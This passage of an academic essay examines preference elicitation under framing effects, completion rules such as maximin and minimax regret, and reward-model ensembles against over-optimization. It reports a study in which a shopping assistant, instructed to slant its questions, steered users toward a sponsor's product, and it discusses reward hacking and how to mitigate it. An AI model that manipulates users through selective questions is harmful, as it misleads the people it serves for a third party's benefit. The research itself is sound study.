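| Question | What the answer shows | Guaranteed limit on the loss after the less helpful answer |
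|---|---|---|
| Is b better than c? | Nothing, since b is better for every w | 3 |
| Is a better than c? | Whether w exceeds 1/7 | 2 |
| Is w more than a half? | Whether w exceeds 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Is a better than b? | Whether w exceeds 3/7 | 0 |

One reliable answer about whether w exceeds 3/7 settles the choice between a and b, even though the assistant still doesn't know w exactly. If w is above 3/7, a is better for every remaining value, and if w is below 3/7, b is. A question that splits the range of w in half reduces uncertainty more evenly but is less useful for booking a trip.

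Regan and Boutilier apply this idea to tasks with many steps, where each action in each situation has its own numerical reward. To avoid evaluating every possible question, their program finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret and the rival policy that does best against it. It then picks an uncertain reward that one of the two policies would earn often, and asks whether that reward is above the midpoint of its possible range.

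In 20 randomly generated tasks with 50 reward numbers each, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a near-optimal one after fewer than 50. Its questions covered fewer than half of the numbers, and at the end the ranges of possible values still had 68% of their original total length. Another method, which always halved the widest range, cut the total length to 16% but reduced regret more slowly, because many of its questions were about rewards that didn't affect the decision.

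The answers in these experiments were simulated and always correct. The noisy trip user picks a over b only 79% of the time even under the "take" wording, so a single wrong answer could exclude the true value of w, and the calculated regret would still be zero.

### How many questions recent systems need

With real people and a simple form of reward, a few dozen questions may be enough. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked participants to compare possible outcomes of a system for allocating donor hearts, such as deaths on the waiting list against survival after transplant. Each answer ruled out some of the possible weights, and the program chose the next comparison based on those that remained. Participants needed about 40 comparisons on average.

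That number depends on the assumption that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its attributes. The researchers prove that if value could be any function that rises with each attribute, the information needed to find the best outcome for even two people could grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

They also chose what kind of question to ask. Earlier studies had people decide which of two patients should receive an organ, and Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses the means with the ends. If questions about patients and questions about outcomes led to different weights, their argument would be a reason to trust the answers about outcomes. It goes beyond Bernheim and Rangel's test of misunderstanding because it concerns what the answers are for.

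Results for language models are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generated responses from 30 models and compared ways to pick two responses for labelling. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the best methods beat fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones, but training a reward model took about 40,000 comparisons to match the full data set. The best methods picked pairs in which one response was probably much better than the other. Three standard methods, which look for uncertain pairs or for the best responses, raised average benchmark scores by 0.016 to 0.023, compared with 0.046 for random selection and at least 0.12 for the best methods.

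*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one method of selecting pairs on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method had almost no advantage over random pairs when the responses came from the model in training, and it made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. Part of the disagreement may come from the pool of responses, because one model's answers to a prompt vary less than those of 30 models.

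Both studies used labels from AI judges, and neither varied the frame. A large difference in quality probably makes a comparison less likely to reverse when the frame changes, so the methods that did best for Melikidze and colleagues may save labels partly by avoiding the pairs that P* leaves unranked. Selection by regret instead picks the comparison on which the admissible rewards disagree, and when those rewards come from different frames, changing the frame reverses that comparison.

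### When the new question has a frame of its own

The most useful question in the table is whether a is better than b. The assistant has already asked it twice and received opposite answers. If it asks again, the user will say a in the "take" wording and b in the "turn down" wording. The assistant can also predict the answer to every other question about the trips, because it knows the values under both wordings.

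The developer could get new information only by asking the question in a third form, which would show the user's choice under a third frame. Suppose the user answers a. If the developer adds this answer to the domain, P* still leaves a and b unranked, because the user chose b under the "turn down" wording. The answer settles the pair only if the developer also drops that wording, which requires the kind of justification that Bernheim and Rangel demand. So new questions can resolve uncertainty about the rewards within a frame, but they can't resolve a conflict between frames unless the developer has a reason to trust the new frame more.

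Even answers that are honest and never reverse can mislead if someone else chooses the question. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated a shopping assistant that asks one question and then recommends one of two products. In one case, headphones A are much better on one attribute, headphones B are more comfortable, and the two are equal on battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The user truthfully says comfort, and the assistant recommends B, even if the user cares most about the attribute the question left out, on which A is much better.

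When Li told the questioning model to slant its questions this way, the assistant recommended the sponsor's product in 70% of 40 cases, up from 40% with neutral questions. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's interest but told the model to stay helpful, changed no recommendations.

Calculating the largest possible regret gives some protection here. Li certified a recommendation only if its regret was small under every set of weights consistent with the answer. Of the 40 cases, 34 passed after neutral questions, but only 16 passed after slanted ones. The calculation can detect when a question leaves important weights undetermined, but not when a question changes the answer, because it relies on the answer being correct.

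### Questions that are less exposed to framing

An assistant could show both framings together: "You would take a rather than b, but you would also turn down a rather than b. Which trip do you want?" This question still has a frame, because one of the two answers has to come first. But it may meet Bernheim and Rangel's condition for giving some choices precedence. If the "take" wording leads people to overlook the long journey, and the "turn down" wording leads them to overlook the dream destination, each separate answer rests on incomplete attention, and the joint question corrects both.

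The developer can test this by asking users, after each separate answer, to list the advantages and drawbacks of each trip. If they can list them all, they understood the options and merely weighed the advantages and drawbacks differently, so the case for removing the separate answers fails.

Letting people answer "cannot compare" avoids forcing a ranking where they have none. Benavoli and colleagues give a practical reason to offer this option. In the game they analyse, an assistant has less reason to defer to an undecided user if it mistakes the user's reversals for irrationality and is too sure of what the user wants.

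A user who answers "I'm not sure" may find the options nearly equal or may be torn between them, and the learner has to tell which. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating the answer as a sign that the value is very close to the number in the question, and Zilberstein and colleagues similarly treat a tie as a difference within a small margin. With a margin of 0.5, a tie between trips a and b would place w between 0.36 and 0.5, and the assistant would conclude that the wrong trip is at most 0.5 worse than the right one. If the user is torn between the trips, w could still lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the wrong trip could be worse by 3 or 4.

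An interface therefore needs separate answers for "equally good" and "cannot compare". *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) adds another useful answer for questions that show only a few attributes: "none of these attributes matters". This would have only partly helped the headphone buyer, who cared about comfort, but less than about the missing attribute. None of these answers would identify the many people who reverse a choice without feeling undecided.

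The assistant can also stop inferring and offer a and b at the time of booking. It has already ruled out c, so whichever trip the user picks, P* ranks no available trip above it. The order of the list may sway the choice, but only between options that the evidence has not ruled out. This is practical for a trip but not for a reward model that scores thousands of responses during training. It also favors people's choices in the moment over their earlier plans when the two conflict, so someone who intends to eat a salad but picks cake at the table gets cake.

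### Does reflection reveal a preference or create one?

Asking for reasons might make people consider both the strengths and the flaws of an option. According to the accentuation hypothesis, which Douglas Wedell proposed and Ganzach favours, choosing and rejecting differ because people feel more need to justify choosing an option than rejecting one. If so, requiring reasons for both should reduce the difference. The annotation experiments did not test this, and their findings about stated reasons are discouraging.

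In the choice-blindness experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, one participant picked a response that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, as the participant's choice, and the participant defended it as specific and accurate. Across the experiment, justifications written after an unnoticed swap were as long as justifications of real choices and took as long to write. Nine participants pointed out no swaps when they happened but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

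People's stated reasons may also add little information. Participants in the transplant study could explain their answers in their own words, and Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations to language models to predict further choices. None of the models was more accurate than the weighted sum fitted to the comparisons.

Greater consistency also doesn't show that reflection has uncovered a stable preference. According to *Aligning to Illusions*, some AI judges reject a false account of their choice by matching text against their earlier reasoning, and a person who can reread their reasons might stay consistent in the same way. The paper recommends asking people to state their criteria before they choose. This prevents them from inventing criteria to defend a choice they have already made, though the wording of the request could still affect which criteria they give.

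The answer to one question can also change what people choose later. In experiments cited in *Aligning to Illusions*, false feedback about which face people had preferred affected their later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If the trip user settles on a after the joint question and then chooses a every time, they may have preferred a all along, or the question may have created the preference.

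A developer can partly separate these explanations by randomizing which framing comes first. Suppose 60% of users settle on a in both groups and stick to their choices a week later. Then the order had no visible effect on the group as a whole. If instead 75% settle on a when "take" comes first and 45% when "turn down" comes first, users may stick to their choices just as consistently, but the order determined what many of them chose.

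Bernheim and Rangel treat choices as guidance whatever produces them, so they do not require a preference to exist before the question is asked. Someone who accepts their view can use the later, more consistent choices. But whoever designs the question then helps determine what counts as better for the user, and has to justify the design by something other than the consistency of the answers.

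## Rules for choosing among undominated actions

Sometimes an assistant has to book a trip without asking another question. Trip b dominates trip c, but a and b are both undominated, meaning no available trip is better than either under every reward in the admissible set. The assistant needs a completion rule to choose between a and b.

### Three rules that disagree

Write u_d(x) for the value of option x under frame d. The most common completion rules are:

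- Maximin picks the option with the highest worst value, min_d u_d(x).
- Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of x under frame d is max_y u_d(y) − u_d(x).
- Averaging gives each frame a weight w_d, with weights that add up to 1, and picks the option with the highest Σ_d w_d u_d(x).

| | a | b | c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under "take" | 10 | 6 | 4 | |
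| Value under "turn down" | 2 | 5 | 3 | |
| Lowest value | 2 | 5 | 3 | b |
| Largest regret | 3 | 4 | 6 | a |
| Equal average | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | a |

Maximin protects the user from the worst case but ignores how much better a is under the "take" wording. Minimax regret, which is Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule applied to planning, takes that into account. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge behaviour by comparing it with what someone could have done instead. But they measure regret within a single reward, so their results don't show that people want to limit the largest regret across several conflicting rewards, as minimax regret does.

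Averaging treats the conflict as ordinary uncertainty, with w_d as the probability that frame d reveals the right values. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) studies a planner who is unsure what a person prefers because their choices conflict across frames. It adapts both expected utility, which averages, and theories of ambiguity aversion, in which a decision maker dislikes relying on unknown probabilities.

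The rules also respond differently when the developer adds a frame or an option. If the developer adds a paraphrase of the "turn down" question that produces the same values as the original, the equal average of a falls to 4.7 and that of b to 5.3, so averaging now picks b. The other two rules are unaffected. If instead a new trip becomes available, worth 3 under "take" and 8 under "turn down", the largest regret of a rises from 3 to 6, so minimax regret switches from a to b, although it does not pick the new trip.

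### Changing the units of one frame

Now multiply every value in the "turn down" column by ten, which makes a worth 20, b worth 50 and c worth 30 under that wording:

| | a | b | c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | 10 | 6 | 4 | a |
| Largest regret | 30 | 4 | 20 | b |
| Equal average | 15 | 28 | 17 | b |

All three rules reverse their choice between a and b, even though the order of the trips under each wording hasn't changed and b still dominates c. Averaging and minimax regret switch to b once the factor exceeds 4/3, and maximin switches to a once it exceeds 3.

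A completion rule therefore needs a common scale across frames, which choices within each frame cannot provide, even if they include gambles. If the user says under the "turn down" wording that trip c is as good as a gamble with a one-third chance of b and a two-thirds chance of a, the developer learns that c's value lies a third of the way from a's to b's. But the values of a, c and b could still be 2, 3 and 5, or 20, 30 and 50.

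Maximin needs a common zero as well as a common unit. Adding 10 to every value in the original "turn down" column doesn't change the regrets or the order of the averages, but it changes the lowest values to 10 for a and 6 for b, so maximin picks a. A Bradley–Terry fit cannot determine the zero, because the model uses only differences between values.

One natural choice of zero is the trip the user already has booked. If that trip is b, then a scores +4 under "take" and −3 under "turn down", and maximin keeps b. If it is a, then b scores −4 and +3, and maximin keeps a. The assistant would then keep whichever trip it booked first, so a cautious completion rule may introduce its own framing effect. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2022), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, propose a similar explanation for the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an item than they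 would pay to get it. In their model, people do this because they are cautious and unsure which utility to use.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a method that takes the lowest of several learned rewards. It first subtracts from each reward its average score for other responses to the same prompt, so that the rewards share a common zero. This is reasonable when all the rewards estimate the same thing, since the average response then has one true quality. But if the rewards come from different frames, the average trip may not be equally good under both.

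### How a Bradley–Terry fit sets the scale

A developer who fits a separate Bradley–Terry model for each frame gets scores that appear to share a scale. The unit comes from how decisively people answer. In every frame, a lead of 1 means that an option wins 73% of the labels.

The noisy trip user picks a over b 79% of the time under "take" and 27% of the time under "turn down". The standard formula, without the divisor of 3, turns these shares into a lead of 1.33 for a under "take" and a deficit of 1 under "turn down". The average is slightly positive, so averaging picks a. If the developer improved the layout of the "turn down" page, the user would make fewer accidental choices there. If the divisor for that wording fell from 3 to 1, a's share would drop to 5% and its deficit would grow to 3. The average would become −0.83, and averaging would pick b, although the user's values had not changed.

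On this scale, the frame with the most repeatable answers would dominate the average, even if they are repeatable only because that frame encourages a crude rule of thumb. The usual interpretation of the model is that, within a frame, people answer more consistently when they care more about the outcome, and someone could defend the scale on that basis. Between frames, however, consistency also depends on the page layout or the time allowed. For an AI judge, it depends on a temperature setting that the developer picks. At temperature zero, a judge may give the same answer every time, and the fitted lead then has no upper limit, so it grows until training ends or a penalty on large values stops it.

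### Normalization and majority voting

The developer could instead impose a scale, for example by setting the lowest value in each frame to 0 and the highest to 1. Trip a then scores 1 under "take" and 0 under "turn down", while trip b scores 0.33 under "take" and 1 under "turn down". All three rules pick b, and multiplying a column by ten no longer changes the choice.

However, the result now depends on which trips are on the list. Adding trip d, worth 5 under "take" and 0 under "turn down", makes all three rules switch to a, even though b dominates d. Trip d widens the range of "turn down" values, which shrinks a's disadvantage on that scale. Trip a now scores 1 and 0.4, while b still scores 0.33 and 1.

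*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses another common method, which gives every reward an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before training. With the three original trips weighted equally, all three rules also pick b under this method. Adding d again switches averaging and minimax regret to a, but not maximin.

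Replacing the scores with ranks does not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026) combine scores from several AI judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, and point out that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them across judges. They recommend learning the conversion from a common calibration target if the raw scores lack a meaningful unit. For judges that assess factual accuracy, the target could be a set of verified answers. For two wordings, the target would have to be the user's value for each trip independent of wording, which the developer lacks.

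Majority voting needs no scale at all. Each frame gets one vote on each pair, and the option with more votes ranks higher. With the two original wordings, a and b tie. A third wording breaks the tie but can also create a cycle:

| Frame | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| "Take" | a, b, c |
| "Turn down" | b, c, a |
| A third wording | c, a, b |

Trip a ranks above b in two of the three frames, b ranks above c in two, and c ranks above a in two. An assistant that changed the booking whenever another trip ranked higher in a majority of frames would keep changing it forever.

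The cycle depends on the third wording putting c above b. If b ranks above c in every frame, then any frame that puts c above a also puts b above a, so a majority can't favour both c over a and a over b. If every frame agrees on how to rank one pair out of three options, those three can't form a majority cycle, though cycles that involve other options are still possible.

Majority voting also gives a near-tie as much weight as a large difference. Like averaging, it depends on what counts as a separate frame. A developer who tests five paraphrases of the "take" question and only one "turn down" question has effectively decided the vote in favour of a.

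### One ranking for justification and another for action

In economics, *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) proposes keeping two rankings when a person must act on incomplete evidence. The first is incomplete and contains only preferences the person could convince others are right. The second is complete and guides action, and it may contain any preference that others cannot convince the person is wrong.

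Their model concerns a person who knows how good each outcome is but not how likely it is. The person has a set C of probability distributions and a single utility function u. In the first ranking, f is at least as good as g if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in C. In the second, the person compares the lowest expected utilities:

min over p in C of E_p[u(f)] ≥ min over p in C of E_p[u(g)]

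Two conditions connect the rankings:

- Consistency: if the first ranking puts f at least as high as g, so does the second.
- Caution: if the first ranking does not put an uncertain option at least as high as a sure one, the second puts the sure option at least as high as the uncertain one.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that these conditions lead to maximin if the two rankings also meet standard requirements. For example, both must be transitive and continuous, and the first must rank every pair of sure outcomes. A slightly stronger version of Caution, which requires the sure option to rank strictly higher, makes half the requirements on the second ranking unnecessary.

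To see why, consider a gamble whose expected utility ranges from 2 to 8 across the distributions in C. Its expected utility is above 1 under every distribution, so by Consistency the person chooses it over a sure outcome worth 1. The person chooses a sure outcome worth 3 over the gamble, by the stronger version of Caution, because the gamble's expected utility is below 3 under some distributions. The same reasoning applies to any other sure outcome worth less or more than 2. The gamble must therefore be exactly as good as a sure outcome worth 2, which is the gamble's lowest expected utility.

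This result depends mainly on Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge is a demanding assumption. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) shows, for a related model, that a cautious completion is the most ambiguity-averse one possible. Without Caution, the second ranking can use maximin over a smaller set of distributions. If that ranking must also keep the order of two options unchanged whenever both are mixed with the same third option, the set contains only one distribution, and the person maximizes an average under it.

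In the trips example, the action maximin picks depends on which smaller set of weights is used. If the weight w on the "take" column ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest value is 4.4 for a and 5.3 for b, so maximin picks b. If w ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, the lowest value is 6 for a and 5.5 for b, so maximin picks a.

The argument for two rankings does not transfer directly to conflicts between frames. In Gilboa and colleagues' model, the person is uncertain about facts but can easily rank sure outcomes, whereas the trip user's choices conflict over sure outcomes. Caution also requires options whose value is the same across the whole set, but a trip worth 4 under both wordings would be worth 4 under one and 40 under the other if someone multiplied one column by ten.

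Money can sometimes fill this role. In *Cautious expected utility and the certainty effect*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) describe a person who has a set of utility functions for money. For each function, the person calculates a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that would be just as good, and then values the gamble at the smallest of these amounts. The value of a gamble Z is thus the lowest u⁻¹(E[u(Z)]) over the set, a formula that also appears in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019). Multiplying one utility function by ten has no effect, because the inverse function cancels the change. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also derive this rule as a cautious completion of an incomplete ranking.

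An assistant could convert the value of each trip into money in the same way. Suppose the user values a at €1,500 and b at €1,100 under the "take" wording, but at €700 and €1,000 under the "turn down" wording. The lowest amounts are €700 for a and €1,000 for b, so the cautious choice is b, whatever the units of the original values. This method assumes that a euro is worth the same to the user under both wordings. The question about money is also subject to framing, because the endowment effect makes the answer depend on whether the assistant asks what the user would pay for a trip or what they would accept to give it up.

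### Evidence from reward learning

Developers of language models already use some of these rules, mainly to prevent over-optimization, which happens when training finds responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A developer can train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores cautiously.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining the scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

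−β log E[exp(−r / β)]

Here r is the score from a randomly drawn member of the ensemble, and β controls how cautious the rule is. For very large β the formula gives the average score, and as β approaches zero it gives the lowest. In between, it gives roughly the average minus variance/(2β). If the two columns of trip values were the ensemble, the formula would pick a for β above about 16 and b below that. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to a number that developers already use to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. If an assistant used the formula with that setting, a developer who adjusted the limit could also change which trip the assistant books.

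The approximation can give an action a score below its worst-case value. With β at 1, action a has an average of 6 and a variance of 16, so its score is −2, although its value is at least 2 under both wordings. The variance is also hard to estimate from few models. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an estimate from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

Hahami and colleagues' paper is theoretical, but it summarizes earlier experiments. Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules reduce over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the worst-case rule can do worse than averaging the scores when the ensemble is small or its members make similar mistakes. Hahami and colleagues' explanation is that the worst-case rule discards every score except the lowest.

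Liu and colleagues consider every reward that has a given correlation r with one imperfect reward over the reference policy's behaviour, rather than relying on a few models. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. They tested the method on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and training a language model. On the four tasks in their main results, it achieved better worst-case results than a leading alternative and was competitive on the true reward. The worst-case advantage is partly expected, since the method optimizes worst-case performance. On the language-model task, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward.

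The assumed correlation, r, has a large effect on training. In Liu and colleagues' objective, the penalty for departing from the reference policy has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r relative to the imperfect reward, which is 0.48 when r is 0.9 and 3.2 when r is 0.3. They had no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood-sugar control. They acknowledge that when the true correlation is unknown, it is unclear which worst case is meaningful.

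They also warn that too broad a set makes the policy overly cautious. To narrow it, they tried allowing only weighted sums of known features, such as vehicle speed. This worked best when the true reward depended only on those features. When they evaluated the policies on features left out of training, the narrower set lost much of its advantage, while performance with the broader set hardly changed.

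Adding more reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab calculate that J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to only 1.98. How developers create the differences also matters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that also adapted each model's inner layers resisted over-optimization better than ensembles that varied only the final layer.

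Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from their scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the error were instead part of the response's quality. For frames, this means no completion rule can correct a bias that affects the user's choices under every wording.

### What changes when the rewards come from frames

In nearly all this work, researchers assume that there is one true reward and that the rewards in the set differ because of estimation error. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, for example, fits its rewards to different parts of one data set. With more data, the estimates should converge, so the choice of completion rule eventually stops mattering. The choice continues to matter for the trip table because its two columns don't converge.

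Liu and colleagues could evaluate their language model against a much larger reward model that they treated as ground truth. The same check for the trip user would require a reward that neither wording distorts. A developer could still measure whether users complain about or cancel the assistant's bookings, though these reactions may also depend on how the assistant presents the trip.

The experiments suggest that taking the lowest score across frames might help when frames conflict. A policy trained on one wording might learn to produce responses that lose their appeal under another, and using the lowest score would remove the reward for doing so, much as a cautious ensemble prevents a policy from exploiting the mistakes of a single member. None of these studies tests this, and the developer would still have to put the scores from different frames on a common scale.

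### Does a completion rule respect the chooser?

One argument for completion rules is that the assistant can't avoid acting, since booking nothing is also a decision and the user may like it less than either trip. All of these rules satisfy Consistency, so none would book c while b is available. Whichever of a and b the assistant picks, the user has chosen it over the other under at least one wording. Gilboa and colleagues' framework lets the developer act on the second ranking without claiming that it shows what is better for the user.

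The main objection is that any rule that ranks a against b overrules one of the user's answers. Bernheim and Rangel would require the developer to defend the choice of which answer to overrule, but with a completion rule that choice can depend on the units, which may look like a technical detail. Multiplying one wording's column by a large enough number makes averaging follow that wording alone whenever it ranks the options strictly.

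Some rules can pick an action that the user would not choose under any wording. The fourth trip is worth 8 under "take" and 4.5 under "turn down", which makes it second best under both, so the user would never choose it from the full list. Averaging and minimax regret both pick it. This may be a good compromise, but it is one the assistant makes on the user's behalf.

In *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck show how much can depend on such a judgment. They study a planner who sees that people tend to stick with a default option but doesn't know whether this reflects a preference that matters for welfare or a mistake. Across a broad class of models, the planner cannot determine the best policy without settling that question. Depending on the answer, the planner should either choose the default that the fewest people will want to leave or push people to make an active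 choice.

Gilboa and colleagues' defence of the second ranking is also harder to apply when choosing for someone else. A person choosing for themselves may insist on a preference as long as nobody can convince them that it is wrong. But if an assistant books b for a user, the user can object, "I told you I would take a." The assistant could ask the user how cautious to be, but the answer might depend on the wording of that question too.

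The objection is a convincing reason not to treat a completed ranking as a finding about what is better for the user. It is a weaker reason not to act on one, provided that the developer states the rule and the scale and checks whether other reasonable scales would change the decision. An assistant that books b because of maximin should also record that a and b are unranked, so that it can ask the user if it gets the chance. A policy trained only on the completed ranking loses that information.
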